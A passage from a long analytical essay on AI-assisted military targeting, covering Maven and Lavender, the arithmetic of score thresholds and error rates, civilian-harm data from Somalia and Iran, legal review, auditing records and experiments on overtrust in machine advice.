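The Smart System later gained large language models, which process text rather than images. They help analysts search documents, summarise intelligence and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the models were added and 5,000 afterwards.

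The figure of 5,000 targets a day is better understood as what the system could handle than as what anyone has bombed. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an extract from Manson's book, describes the figures as targets that American forces were "hitting", and attributes them to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. CSIS traces the fivefold gain to one anonymous NGA official, who was talking about the speed of targeting. Manson recalls that American forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days of the war with Iran, or 600 a day.

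Even if it is only a capacity, 5,000 candidates a day has consequences for the people who check them. CSIS reports that in exercises the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to review 5,000 candidates a day, each candidate would get just under three minutes, roughly what Christo's analyst had. The real 5,000 would be spread over many headquarters, but the military gains little from the speed if it adds reviewers in proportion to the number of candidates.

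Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. He may have been confirming that a box contained a vehicle rather than ordering a strike, and the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. He may also have been right nearly every time, and one man's account can't show how common the habit is. But whoever handles the target next may assume that he checked it carefully.

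### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer called Barakat home from an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts what happened next, relying on Manson's book for Maven's role and on NPR's interview with Barakat.

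Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that the three were civilians harmed by mistake. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

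If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal judgement was that the people inside were a threat, which a model that recognises vehicles can't establish. A test of Maven would count this detection as a success, and even as a case where the software outperformed the humans.

The software could have helped protect the three men if it had given the commander time to watch the vehicle before it came near his troops. He may have felt he had no such time during a raid on one of the world's most wanted men. The Barisha raid suggests that better detection makes classification more important, because somebody has to classify each additional object the software finds. An army that improves detection without improving classification may kill people it would previously have overlooked.

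### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, comparing the two years before Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the investigation, dates the arrival to December 2017, again relying on Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, and the deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from them.

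| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up strikes, but so could several other factors.

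The most obvious is a change of rules. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that this replaced the near-certainty standard there with reasonable certainty. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

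Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number from the year before. Nearly all of that first year preceded Maven's arrival in Somalia. The looser rules also applied for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate their effect either.

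The rise in harm per strike might be chance. The rate went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily arise without any change in how carefully the military chose its targets. A single strike on a crowded farm can also noticeably change the average number of deaths per strike.

Estimates of civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia differ. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites a count by New America, a Washington think tank, of 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes over all of Trump's first term. Airwars' minimum for just two of those years is 79. In *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, New America cautions that broad criteria like those Airwars uses can attribute other countries' strikes to the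 United States, though narrow criteria can miss covert American attacks.

The two minimums in the analysis also add up to 104, while Airwars' archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gave a low estimate of 91 reasonably well-supported deaths since 2007. The analysis may therefore include weaker reports, or cases that Airwars added later. According to the same summary, the American military had confirmed only five civilian deaths, which seems implausibly low for a campaign of hundreds of strikes.

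To show that Maven made a difference, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself says that this makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible".

There are still reasons to be suspicious of Maven's role in Somalia. Manson writes that the first generation of models detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. The Somali figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian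 harm, but they don't rule it out either, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement.

### The war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the total had passed 12,000 by 9 April. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. It links to a Reuters report from 20 March, when the count was well below 13,500, so the report is unlikely to be good evidence for the whole campaign.

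Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It doesn't name the tools, but Manson has reported that they include Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model. She told Hendrix, though, that the 1,000 strikes on the first day didn't have to be because of AI. Long preparation can also produce a first day on that scale. In March 2003, after months of planning, the American-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles and flew well over 1,000 sorties on the first day of its main air campaign against Iraq. AI probably makes the most difference later in a war, when the prepared list of targets runs out and forces have to find ones that move.

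On that first day a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

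Livingstone reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on the site was out of date and that former officials blamed people, not AI. If the target file still treated the school as part of the base, its information about the school was at least ten years out of date. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* warned about the technology but acknowledged that it was unknown in March 2026 whether AI had any part in selecting the building. This evidence does not support calling Minab an AI massacre.

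But the former officials' explanation doesn't rule out a role for the software. A platform that combines old records with live video can make a ten-year-old entry look as current as everything else on the map. Heidy Khlaaf, whose institute worked with Airwars on the Christo story, warns that targeting systems chain several algorithms together, each building on the output of the last. If the first input is a false record, the later steps can all work correctly and the system can still identify the wrong building. On the other hand, software that compared the file with recent images might have detected the wall and prompted somebody to look again.

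The strike probably didn't require a hurried decision, because a school doesn't move and a Tomahawk attack on a fixed site at the start of a war normally comes from a list prepared in advance. If an analyst needs two hours to check one file against new images, 25 analysts could check 1,000 files in two ordinary working weeks, which seems a modest amount of work for a military about to start a war.

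Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions may be true of the Minab strike, but the reports about the school concern the information given to the person who approved it. Someone relying on an outdated file can make the same mistake with or without AI, and can make it about more places in a day if software delivers the files faster.

### What the dispute with Anthropic concerned

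The Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed openly in 2026 about how far to trust AI systems. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted to remove these limits and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

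Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that today's most advanced models were not dependable enough to run weapons without human control. The Pentagon's wording would have left that judgement to the military. Neither position is evidence of how accurate Maven is, and Anthropic had been willing to supply Claude for a system in which people approved the targets. The two sides disagreed over whether a model's maker should be able to rule out a use that the customer considers lawful.

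Manson's reporting partly supports the doubts about autonomy, although it concerns image recognition, not language models. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the United States is developing for a possible war with China. Models trained on images of Chinese destroyers sometimes recognised them, but engineers struggled to fit the software to different drones.

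Military planners have told her that mistakes would matter less in a stretch of the Pacific that civilian ships had been warned to leave. This argument is reasonable if the civilian ships have actually left, because a larger share of the ships still there would then be military.

### The case that AI makes targeting more accurate

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Their reasoning deserves attention, although neither gave a measurement of civilian harm.

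Software can analyze footage that nobody would otherwise watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone video went unreviewed, and it may have shown families entering a building. Putting information about civilians and friendly troops on the same map as the target also makes an officer less likely to miss information that another office has.

People and software can also find tanks that the other misses. If the figures of 84 and 60 per cent come from comparable tests, and their misses are independent, at least one of them would find about 94 per cent of the tanks. If the military required both to agree, they would find only about 50 per cent, but with far fewer false alarms. Snow and camouflage can make both miss the same tanks, so the gain from combining them would be smaller. The military also has to choose between finding more targets by accepting either detection and better protecting people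 who aren't targets by requiring both.

The strongest argument for AI-assisted targeting is that it can give analysts more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Maven in its early years, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software let them spend half their time on analysis and the number of targets stayed the same, each target would get nearly 17 times as much analysis time as before. If targets rose from 100 a day to 1,000, each would still get about 1.7 times as much. At 5,000 a day, each would get about a third of what it got before Maven, unless the military hired more analysts.

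## Who sets the threshold, and who checks it?

The public accounts of Maven and Lavender don't include the thresholds those systems used or the names of the people who chose them. Somebody must have picked a number or left a default setting in place. How the threshold is chosen matters because officers with different aims can use the same software to produce very different target lists.

### Five ways to choose

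Suppose an army tries a new scoring system in the invented district, where 20,000 of the million adults are fighters. Its engineers calculate the results each threshold would produce.

| Lowest score marked | People marked | Civilians among them | Precision | Share of fighters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4,000 | 120 | 97% | 19% |
| 90 | 8,000 | 560 | 93% | 37% |
| 80 | 14,000 | 2,100 | 85% | 60% |
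| 70 | 22,000 | 6,600 | 70% | 77% |
| 60 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 50% | 90% |

A commander who will accept one wrong name in ten picks a threshold of 90 from this table. He has to lower it to 70 if his superiors want 20,000 targets, and to 60 if they want him to miss no more than a tenth of the fighters. At 60, half the people on the list are civilians.

A government could instead set a policy that a wrongful killing is as bad as nine missed targets. Under the cost rule, each person marked must be at least 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. Only 89 per cent of the people who score between 90 and 95 are fighters, so the threshold has to be close to 95. If nobody chooses a threshold, the supplier's default applies. Ultralytics' YOLO, a popular civilian program for detecting objects in images, discards detections that score below 0.25 unless the user changes the setting.

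Each method also puts a different person in charge. An accepted error rate has to come from someone with the authority to accept errors, such as a minister or a senior commander. When the threshold is set to produce a wanted number of targets, whoever chooses that number makes the real decision, and may never see the table. Engineers often fix a miss rate for convenience when they compare detectors, as the NSA's analysts did when they measured SKYNET's false alarms at the point where it missed half the known couriers. A president may sign a command policy such as "near certainty", but someone much more junior has to turn those words into a numerical threshold.

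An accepted error rate is the best starting point for setting a threshold, provided it applies to the people just above the threshold as well as to the whole list. The evidence then determines how many people become targets. If a headquarters starts from a number of targets instead, it has to choose a standard of evidence that fills the quota.

### Lowering the bar without deciding to

Suppose the threshold is 80 and the chief of operations asks for 8,000 more names. An analyst lowers the threshold to 70. Of the 8,000 people this adds, 4,500 are civilians. The chief's order didn't mention scores, and the analyst only changed a setting. No one has recorded a decision to target people who are more likely to be civilians than fighters. B., the senior Israeli officer, described much the same thing, saying the army lowered Lavender's threshold when superiors shouted for more targets.

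Analysts can also meet the quota without changing the threshold. They can widen the definition of a fighter, or retrain the software on looser examples so that more people score above 80. They can spend less time on each file, which usually means rejecting fewer people. An inspector who checked only the threshold would miss these changes.

Rewards can have the same effect. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), Anna Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, criticises targeting software that sets high quotas for hits and awards points that units can exchange for more weapons. Ukraine runs such a points scheme. Units must submit video of their hits, which at least leaves a record, but they earn no points for deciding that someone probably isn't a soldier.

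Paperwork can also affect the threshold. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons against drones. Officials who reject a request must now send a signed explanation to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. There are good reasons to do this for drones, which arrive quickly and carry no crew. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, according to the announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. But if a headquarters treated human targets this way, officers would have to justify refusing a doubtful strike but not approving one. A rule to protect civilians would instead require a signed explanation from anyone who lowers a threshold.

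### Whose appetite for risk?

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues offer a procedure for judging whether the risk from an autonomous weapon is acceptable. It would also suit scored lists, where someone must decide whether one wrong name in ten is acceptable. The procedure combines the size of the risk (how likely harm is and how bad it would be), "risk appetite" (the amount of risk that an organisation or person will take in pursuit of their objectives), and the quality of the knowledge behind the estimates. An error rate from a single exercise therefore counts for less than the same rate from years of tests.

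One proposal is to estimate the size of the risk with a framework borrowed from the UN's climate panel. It separates the hazard (the software's errors, the size of the warhead) from exposure (who is within reach), vulnerability (who can't get away) and response (safeguards such as a time limit, a remote shut-off or an outside audit). With the same error rate, a weapon can therefore pose a small risk over an empty training ground and a very large one over a town where thousands of people have no way to leave. The estimated risk would then determine whether the weapon should be banned, allowed under conditions or broadly allowed.

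The definition of risk appetite works well for a company that risks its own money, but it is difficult to apply to an army. When an army accepts a 10 per cent error rate in pursuit of its own objectives, most of the people killed by the errors live on the other side of the front. Blanchard and his co-authors want a legitimate forum of everyone with a stake to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they concede that it is harder to say who belongs in that forum internationally than within one country.

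If the forum included the civilians who would be scored, it would represent the people with the most to lose. But they could hardly take part during a war, and an enemy government speaking for them might demand an error rate of zero just to stop the strikes. Governments could instead negotiate before a war, when each still has to imagine its own citizens on another state's target list. That would work best between states that fear each other equally. A state that expects to carry out most of the strikes has little reason to accept a strict limit, which may help explain why talks on autonomous weapons have gone so slowly.

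For now, each government sets its own threshold. Within a government, people who answer to voters or a legislature should set the accepted error rate, and commanders should be free to apply a stricter one. Engineers can say how many fighters each threshold would miss, but they don't have the authority to decide what number of mistaken civilian deaths is acceptable.

### What a test can show

Once someone has set an error rate, the army has to find out whether its system meets it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, uses the example of a rifle to show why a single reliability score is misleading. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, though less often if the marine using it keeps it clean. Reliability therefore has to be judged for a particular task and a particular user. A weapon can also fail predictably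 while working exactly as designed. For example, an anti-radiation missile fired near civilian transmitters may hit one of them.

Software that learns from examples is harder to test than a rifle. The advocacy group ARI warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be. A good test would therefore use people from the area where the army plans to fight, including the civilians most likely to resemble fighters, such as journalists, taxi drivers and fighters' relatives. Someone other than the developers should determine which of these people are fighters and keep the answers from the developers.

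The number of cases matters too. Suppose checkers draw 300 names at random from a list of 30,000 and find that 270 are correct, or 90 per cent. Another 300 names would give a slightly different result. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The list therefore probably contains between about 2,000 and 4,000 wrong names. The margin given earlier for the Lavender sample comes from the same formula. To halve the margin, the checkers would need four times as many cases.

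The margin of error is much wider for people near the threshold. In the earlier list of 10,000, the bottom thousand were only 57 per cent likely to be fighters. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, giving a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. The checkers would need a separate, larger sample of that group to tell whether 40 or 75 per cent of its members were fighters.

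Showing that an error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a mistake. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Even a system with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would fail this test almost four times in five. An army might be tempted to repeat the test until the system passed. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a pass is weak evidence unless the army discloses how many tests it ran.

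Confirming a lower error rate takes a larger test. To reach 90 per cent precision, the system in the first invented district could wrongly mark no more than 0.18 per cent of civilians. To show that it met this limit, testers would need to try it on about 1,660 people whom they knew to be civilians, and it would have to mark none of them wrongly. These calculations account only for chance in sampling, not for mistakes by the checkers.

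Missed fighters are even harder to count. In that first district, 4,000 of the 974,200 people the system left unmarked were fighters, so a random sample of 300 unmarked people would contain only one or two fighters. An army that sets its threshold by the share of fighters it is willing to miss therefore has to estimate that share from fighters it already knows about, who may be the easiest to find.

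### Lawyers and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state does this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The article was written for things like missiles and mines, which don't change much after the review, but a scoring system can change substantially in an afternoon. If lawyers approved the system in the table at a threshold of 90, their approval shouldn't cover it at 60, where the list contains 32 times as many civilians. A lower threshold or a retrained model should trigger a new review. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. It should count where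 officers routinely act on its lists.

A short deadline limits what a legal review can achieve. Hegseth's counter-drone memo calls for reviews to be finished within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but not to order more tests if the report is poor.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that approval when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

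The directive covers weapons, so it barely addresses software that draws up lists of targets. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend it to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. No confirmed report shows that the Pentagon has since done so. Even a good revision might not last, because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress, as a critic in Small Wars Journal (2026) points out.

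A law would be harder to undo. In July 2026, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill that would require human oversight or approval whenever the military deliberately uses an AI-enabled weapon to kill, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would also make the Pentagon identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending such an attack. For five years, they would have to verify the system's targets with a second source that doesn't come from AI. This could remove many wrong names if the second source is independent, but an informant may not be if officers question him only because the software flagged his neighbour.

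The Pentagon also has softer rules. A 2021 memo sets out six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring after deployment, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how well the Pentagon follows them. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), though some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if the GAO had picked its ten at random, the share of all projects whose officials didn't know could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

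The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Three people can't do much independent checking of 300 projects, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

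### Why checks after a strike are weaker

In a test, somebody knows the right answers, but after a bombing, investigators may be working from a collapsed building in enemy territory and a body with no uniform or papers. The dead man's relatives have reasons to say he was a civilian, while the army has reasons to say he was a fighter. Even an honest investigator who hears both may not be able to decide which he was.

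As in the drone campaigns, the mistakes investigators miss make the identifications look more accurate than they were. A commander who wants more targets may reasonably conclude from such records that a lower threshold would be acceptable.

An army notices a fighter it missed much more easily than a civilian it killed by mistake. If the software misses a fighter, he may fire a rocket the next day, and somebody will ask why he wasn't on the list. When a shopkeeper is killed and recorded as a militant, nothing similar prompts headquarters to look for the error. An army that adjusts its threshold in response to the mistakes it hears about will therefore tend to lower the threshold, even if nobody there wants to kill civilians.

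Militaries also set their own standard of proof for accepting reports of civilian deaths. The American-led coalition against Islamic State classed a report as credible only if it concluded that a coalition strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments and reported in December 2021 that officials had often dismissed claims because brief video footage showed no bodies, although it could not have shown bodies under rubble. The ACLU lawyer Hina Shamsi cited the newspaper's reporting on these flawed dismissals to the Senate (Shamsi (2022), in *Responses to Questions for the Record*).

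"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for deciding a single case, and civil courts use it, but it works badly for counting how many reports are true. If the military receives 100 reports and each has a 40 per cent chance of being true, about 40 are true, but the military will accept none of them. An office that wanted to know how well its thresholds were working would add up the probabilities and record an estimated 40 true reports.

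The Pentagon has people whose job is to look for such problems. Its inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026, Defense News reported that September. Congress also required the Pentagon by law to set up a centre on protecting civilians. The second Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first, an unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

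An inspector general can see classified files that journalists can't, but usually checks whether the department followed its own procedures, as the one reviewing the boat strikes will. If those procedures allow a threshold at which half the people marked are civilians, a unit that uses it can still pass the review.

### Can anyone audit the decision?

The hearing took place on 16 September 2026 before the *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* panel of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't write legislation. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was unlikely to establish what thresholds the military uses.

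Joseph Chapa, one of the witnesses, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, suggested judging human control by whether the decisions can be audited, according to Defense News. This test is more demanding than asking whether a person approved the strike. Christo's analyst approved him as a target after reading only part of his file, but nobody could find that out later unless the army kept the file as it stood that day.

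Hehir also notes that the Pentagon couldn't determine whether it had used AI in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, so it seems to fail this test. If that is accurate, even an investigator with every security clearance would find no answer. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the United States hasn't disclosed whether AI played a part in the Minab school strike. In that case, the answer may exist in a classified file.

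An outside auditor would need at least these records:

| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Software version, training data and every test result, including failures | Whether the system ever met the accepted error rate |
| The threshold in force, with the date, author and reason for each change | Whether somebody lowered it to meet a quota |
| The person's score and the evidence behind it, saved as they stood at the time | Whether the case was strong or barely passed |
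| What the reviewer opened, for how long, and what else he approved or rejected that day | Whether the review removed any errors |
| The casualty estimate, the allowance and who approved the strike | Whether the right person made the decision |
| The later finding on who died, with the evidence for it | Whether the army's precision figure is believable |
| A random sample of people the system scored but didn't mark | How many fighters it missed |

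The software produces most of these records as it runs. If the saved file for each person took up ten megabytes, the files for all 37,000 people on Lavender's list would fit on one laptop. The Pentagon already asks for some of these records in software development. Since 8 September 2026, its programmers have had to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule doesn't cover targeting, but the Pentagon can keep similar records to trace the origin of a target.

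The serious objection to publishing the files is that they contain information the army has good reason to keep secret. If al-Shabaab learned which calling habits raised a person's score, its members would change those habits, and the people who still had them would mostly be civilians. A file might also reveal an informant's name or show that the army can read a particular messaging service.

The reasons for keeping the files secret don't justify withholding them from an auditor with a security clearance. Governments already show secrets to inspectors general, the GAO and legislative committees. In October 2026, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on how the administration keeps records of the AI it uses in military operations (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Wilkinson also reports the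 National Archives' position that officials should keep AI outputs they rely on.

Some results would also be safe to publish. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that auditors checked 1,200 names from last year's list and found 1,010 correct. Even the threshold is of little use to an enemy who doesn't know how the software calculates the score. To reveal any later tampering, the army could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that discloses nothing about their contents but no longer matches the records if anyone alters them.

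The weakness of cleared auditors is that the public has to take their findings on trust. They work for the same government as the people they check, and they can't show a bereaved family the file. American law allows the defense secretary to stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, although he has to explain his decision to Congress. Allied governments could lend each other auditors to make the checks more independent, but few armies would let a foreign official read their intelligence on someone they had killed by mistake.

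## Does a person who approves a scored target still exercise judgement?

A person who approves a scored target exercises judgement if they have evidence beyond the score, enough time to weigh it and the authority to refuse, and if they sometimes refuse for good reasons. An army can check all four conditions. Christo's analyst had evidence beyond the score of seven, but he had three minutes to read it and didn't understand the dialect. If he had seen only the score, he would have had nothing to weigh, even with a whole day.

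The number of names an analyst rejects doesn't show whether the rejections were sound. Suppose two analysts each review a list of 900 fighters and 100 civilians, and each rejects 100 names. The first rejects ten civilians, which is no better than chance, so precision (the share of approved people who are fighters) stays at 90 per cent. The second rejects 60 civilians, which raises precision to almost 96 per cent. To tell the two analysts apart, the army has to investigate some of the people they reject as well as some of those they approve.

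Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person making a life-and-death decision must be able to justify it with facts about the case. "He was at the launch site on both nights when rockets were fired" would qualify, but "the system is usually right" wouldn't. They accept that it can be reasonable to trust a system that is more reliable than oneself, even when one suspects a mistake in a particular output. But if a system were so good that analysts should always defer to it, their approval would remove no errors, and the army shouldn't count that approval as a safeguard.

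### Twenty seconds or two hours

The time an analyst can spend on each target depends on how many targets a headquarters wants, such as 1,000 a day, and how many analysts it employs.

| Time per target | Person-hours a day | Analysts needed on ten-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 200 |

One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, enough time for most adults to read about 80 words. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American military cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and think that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Whoever is right about Gaza, a headquarters that wants five analysts to approve 1,000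 targets a day is choosing to leave most of the files unread.

Analysts can spend more time on targets with scores near the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common. Twenty analysts on ten-hour shifts have 200 hours, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. They could instead spend five minutes on each of 900 targets and 75 minutes on each of the 100 nearest the threshold. Some of the longer reviews should still go to randomly chosen people with high scores, because those scores can also be wrong. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief, was a top scorer in the SKYNET slides.

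### How the threshold changes the question

Without a list, an analyst has to ask whether a man is a fighter, and if the file contains nothing useful, the analyst cannot tell. Once the man's score has crossed the threshold, the analyst is more likely to ask whether there is a reason to overrule the list. An empty file then counts in favour of the strike, because the man is treated as a fighter until somebody finds evidence to clear him. This reverses the legal rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

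How much the absence of such evidence should reassure anyone depends on how hard the analyst looked. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people just above the threshold are fighters. Every civilian's file contains something that would clear him, such as a record of his shop, and no fighter's file does. A three-minute review finds the evidence for one civilian in five. If it finds nothing, the chance that the man is a fighter rises only to

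0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.74

A two-hour review that finds the evidence of civilian status for four out of five civilians would raise the probability that an approved target is a combatant to 92 per cent. In both cases, the analyst can truthfully report that he found no reason to reject the target.

Like Patriot's icons, a marked name on a list can hide the fact that a case was borderline. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that facial recognition software calculates only a probability that two images show the same person, but reports either a match or no match.

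Rules that require a written explanation for refusals, like the one in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, can make refusal harder still. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that staff under such rules may gradually stop disagreeing with the system. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a ten-minute form, an analyst with three minutes per target falls further behind with each rejection.

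### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators after researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though they didn't know it. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

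The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, online experiment had 423. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from an initial 72 per cent to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Participants were less willing to give up the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy", which suggests that they took the imaginary killing seriously.

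The volunteers may not have been foolish to switch. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time has odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of his first answer. If he believes the robot is independently right 80 per cent of the time, its disagreement is 4 to 1 evidence against that answer, and he should change his mind. The mistake was to believe the robot was that accurate, since it had described itself as fallible and nobody had said how often it was right.

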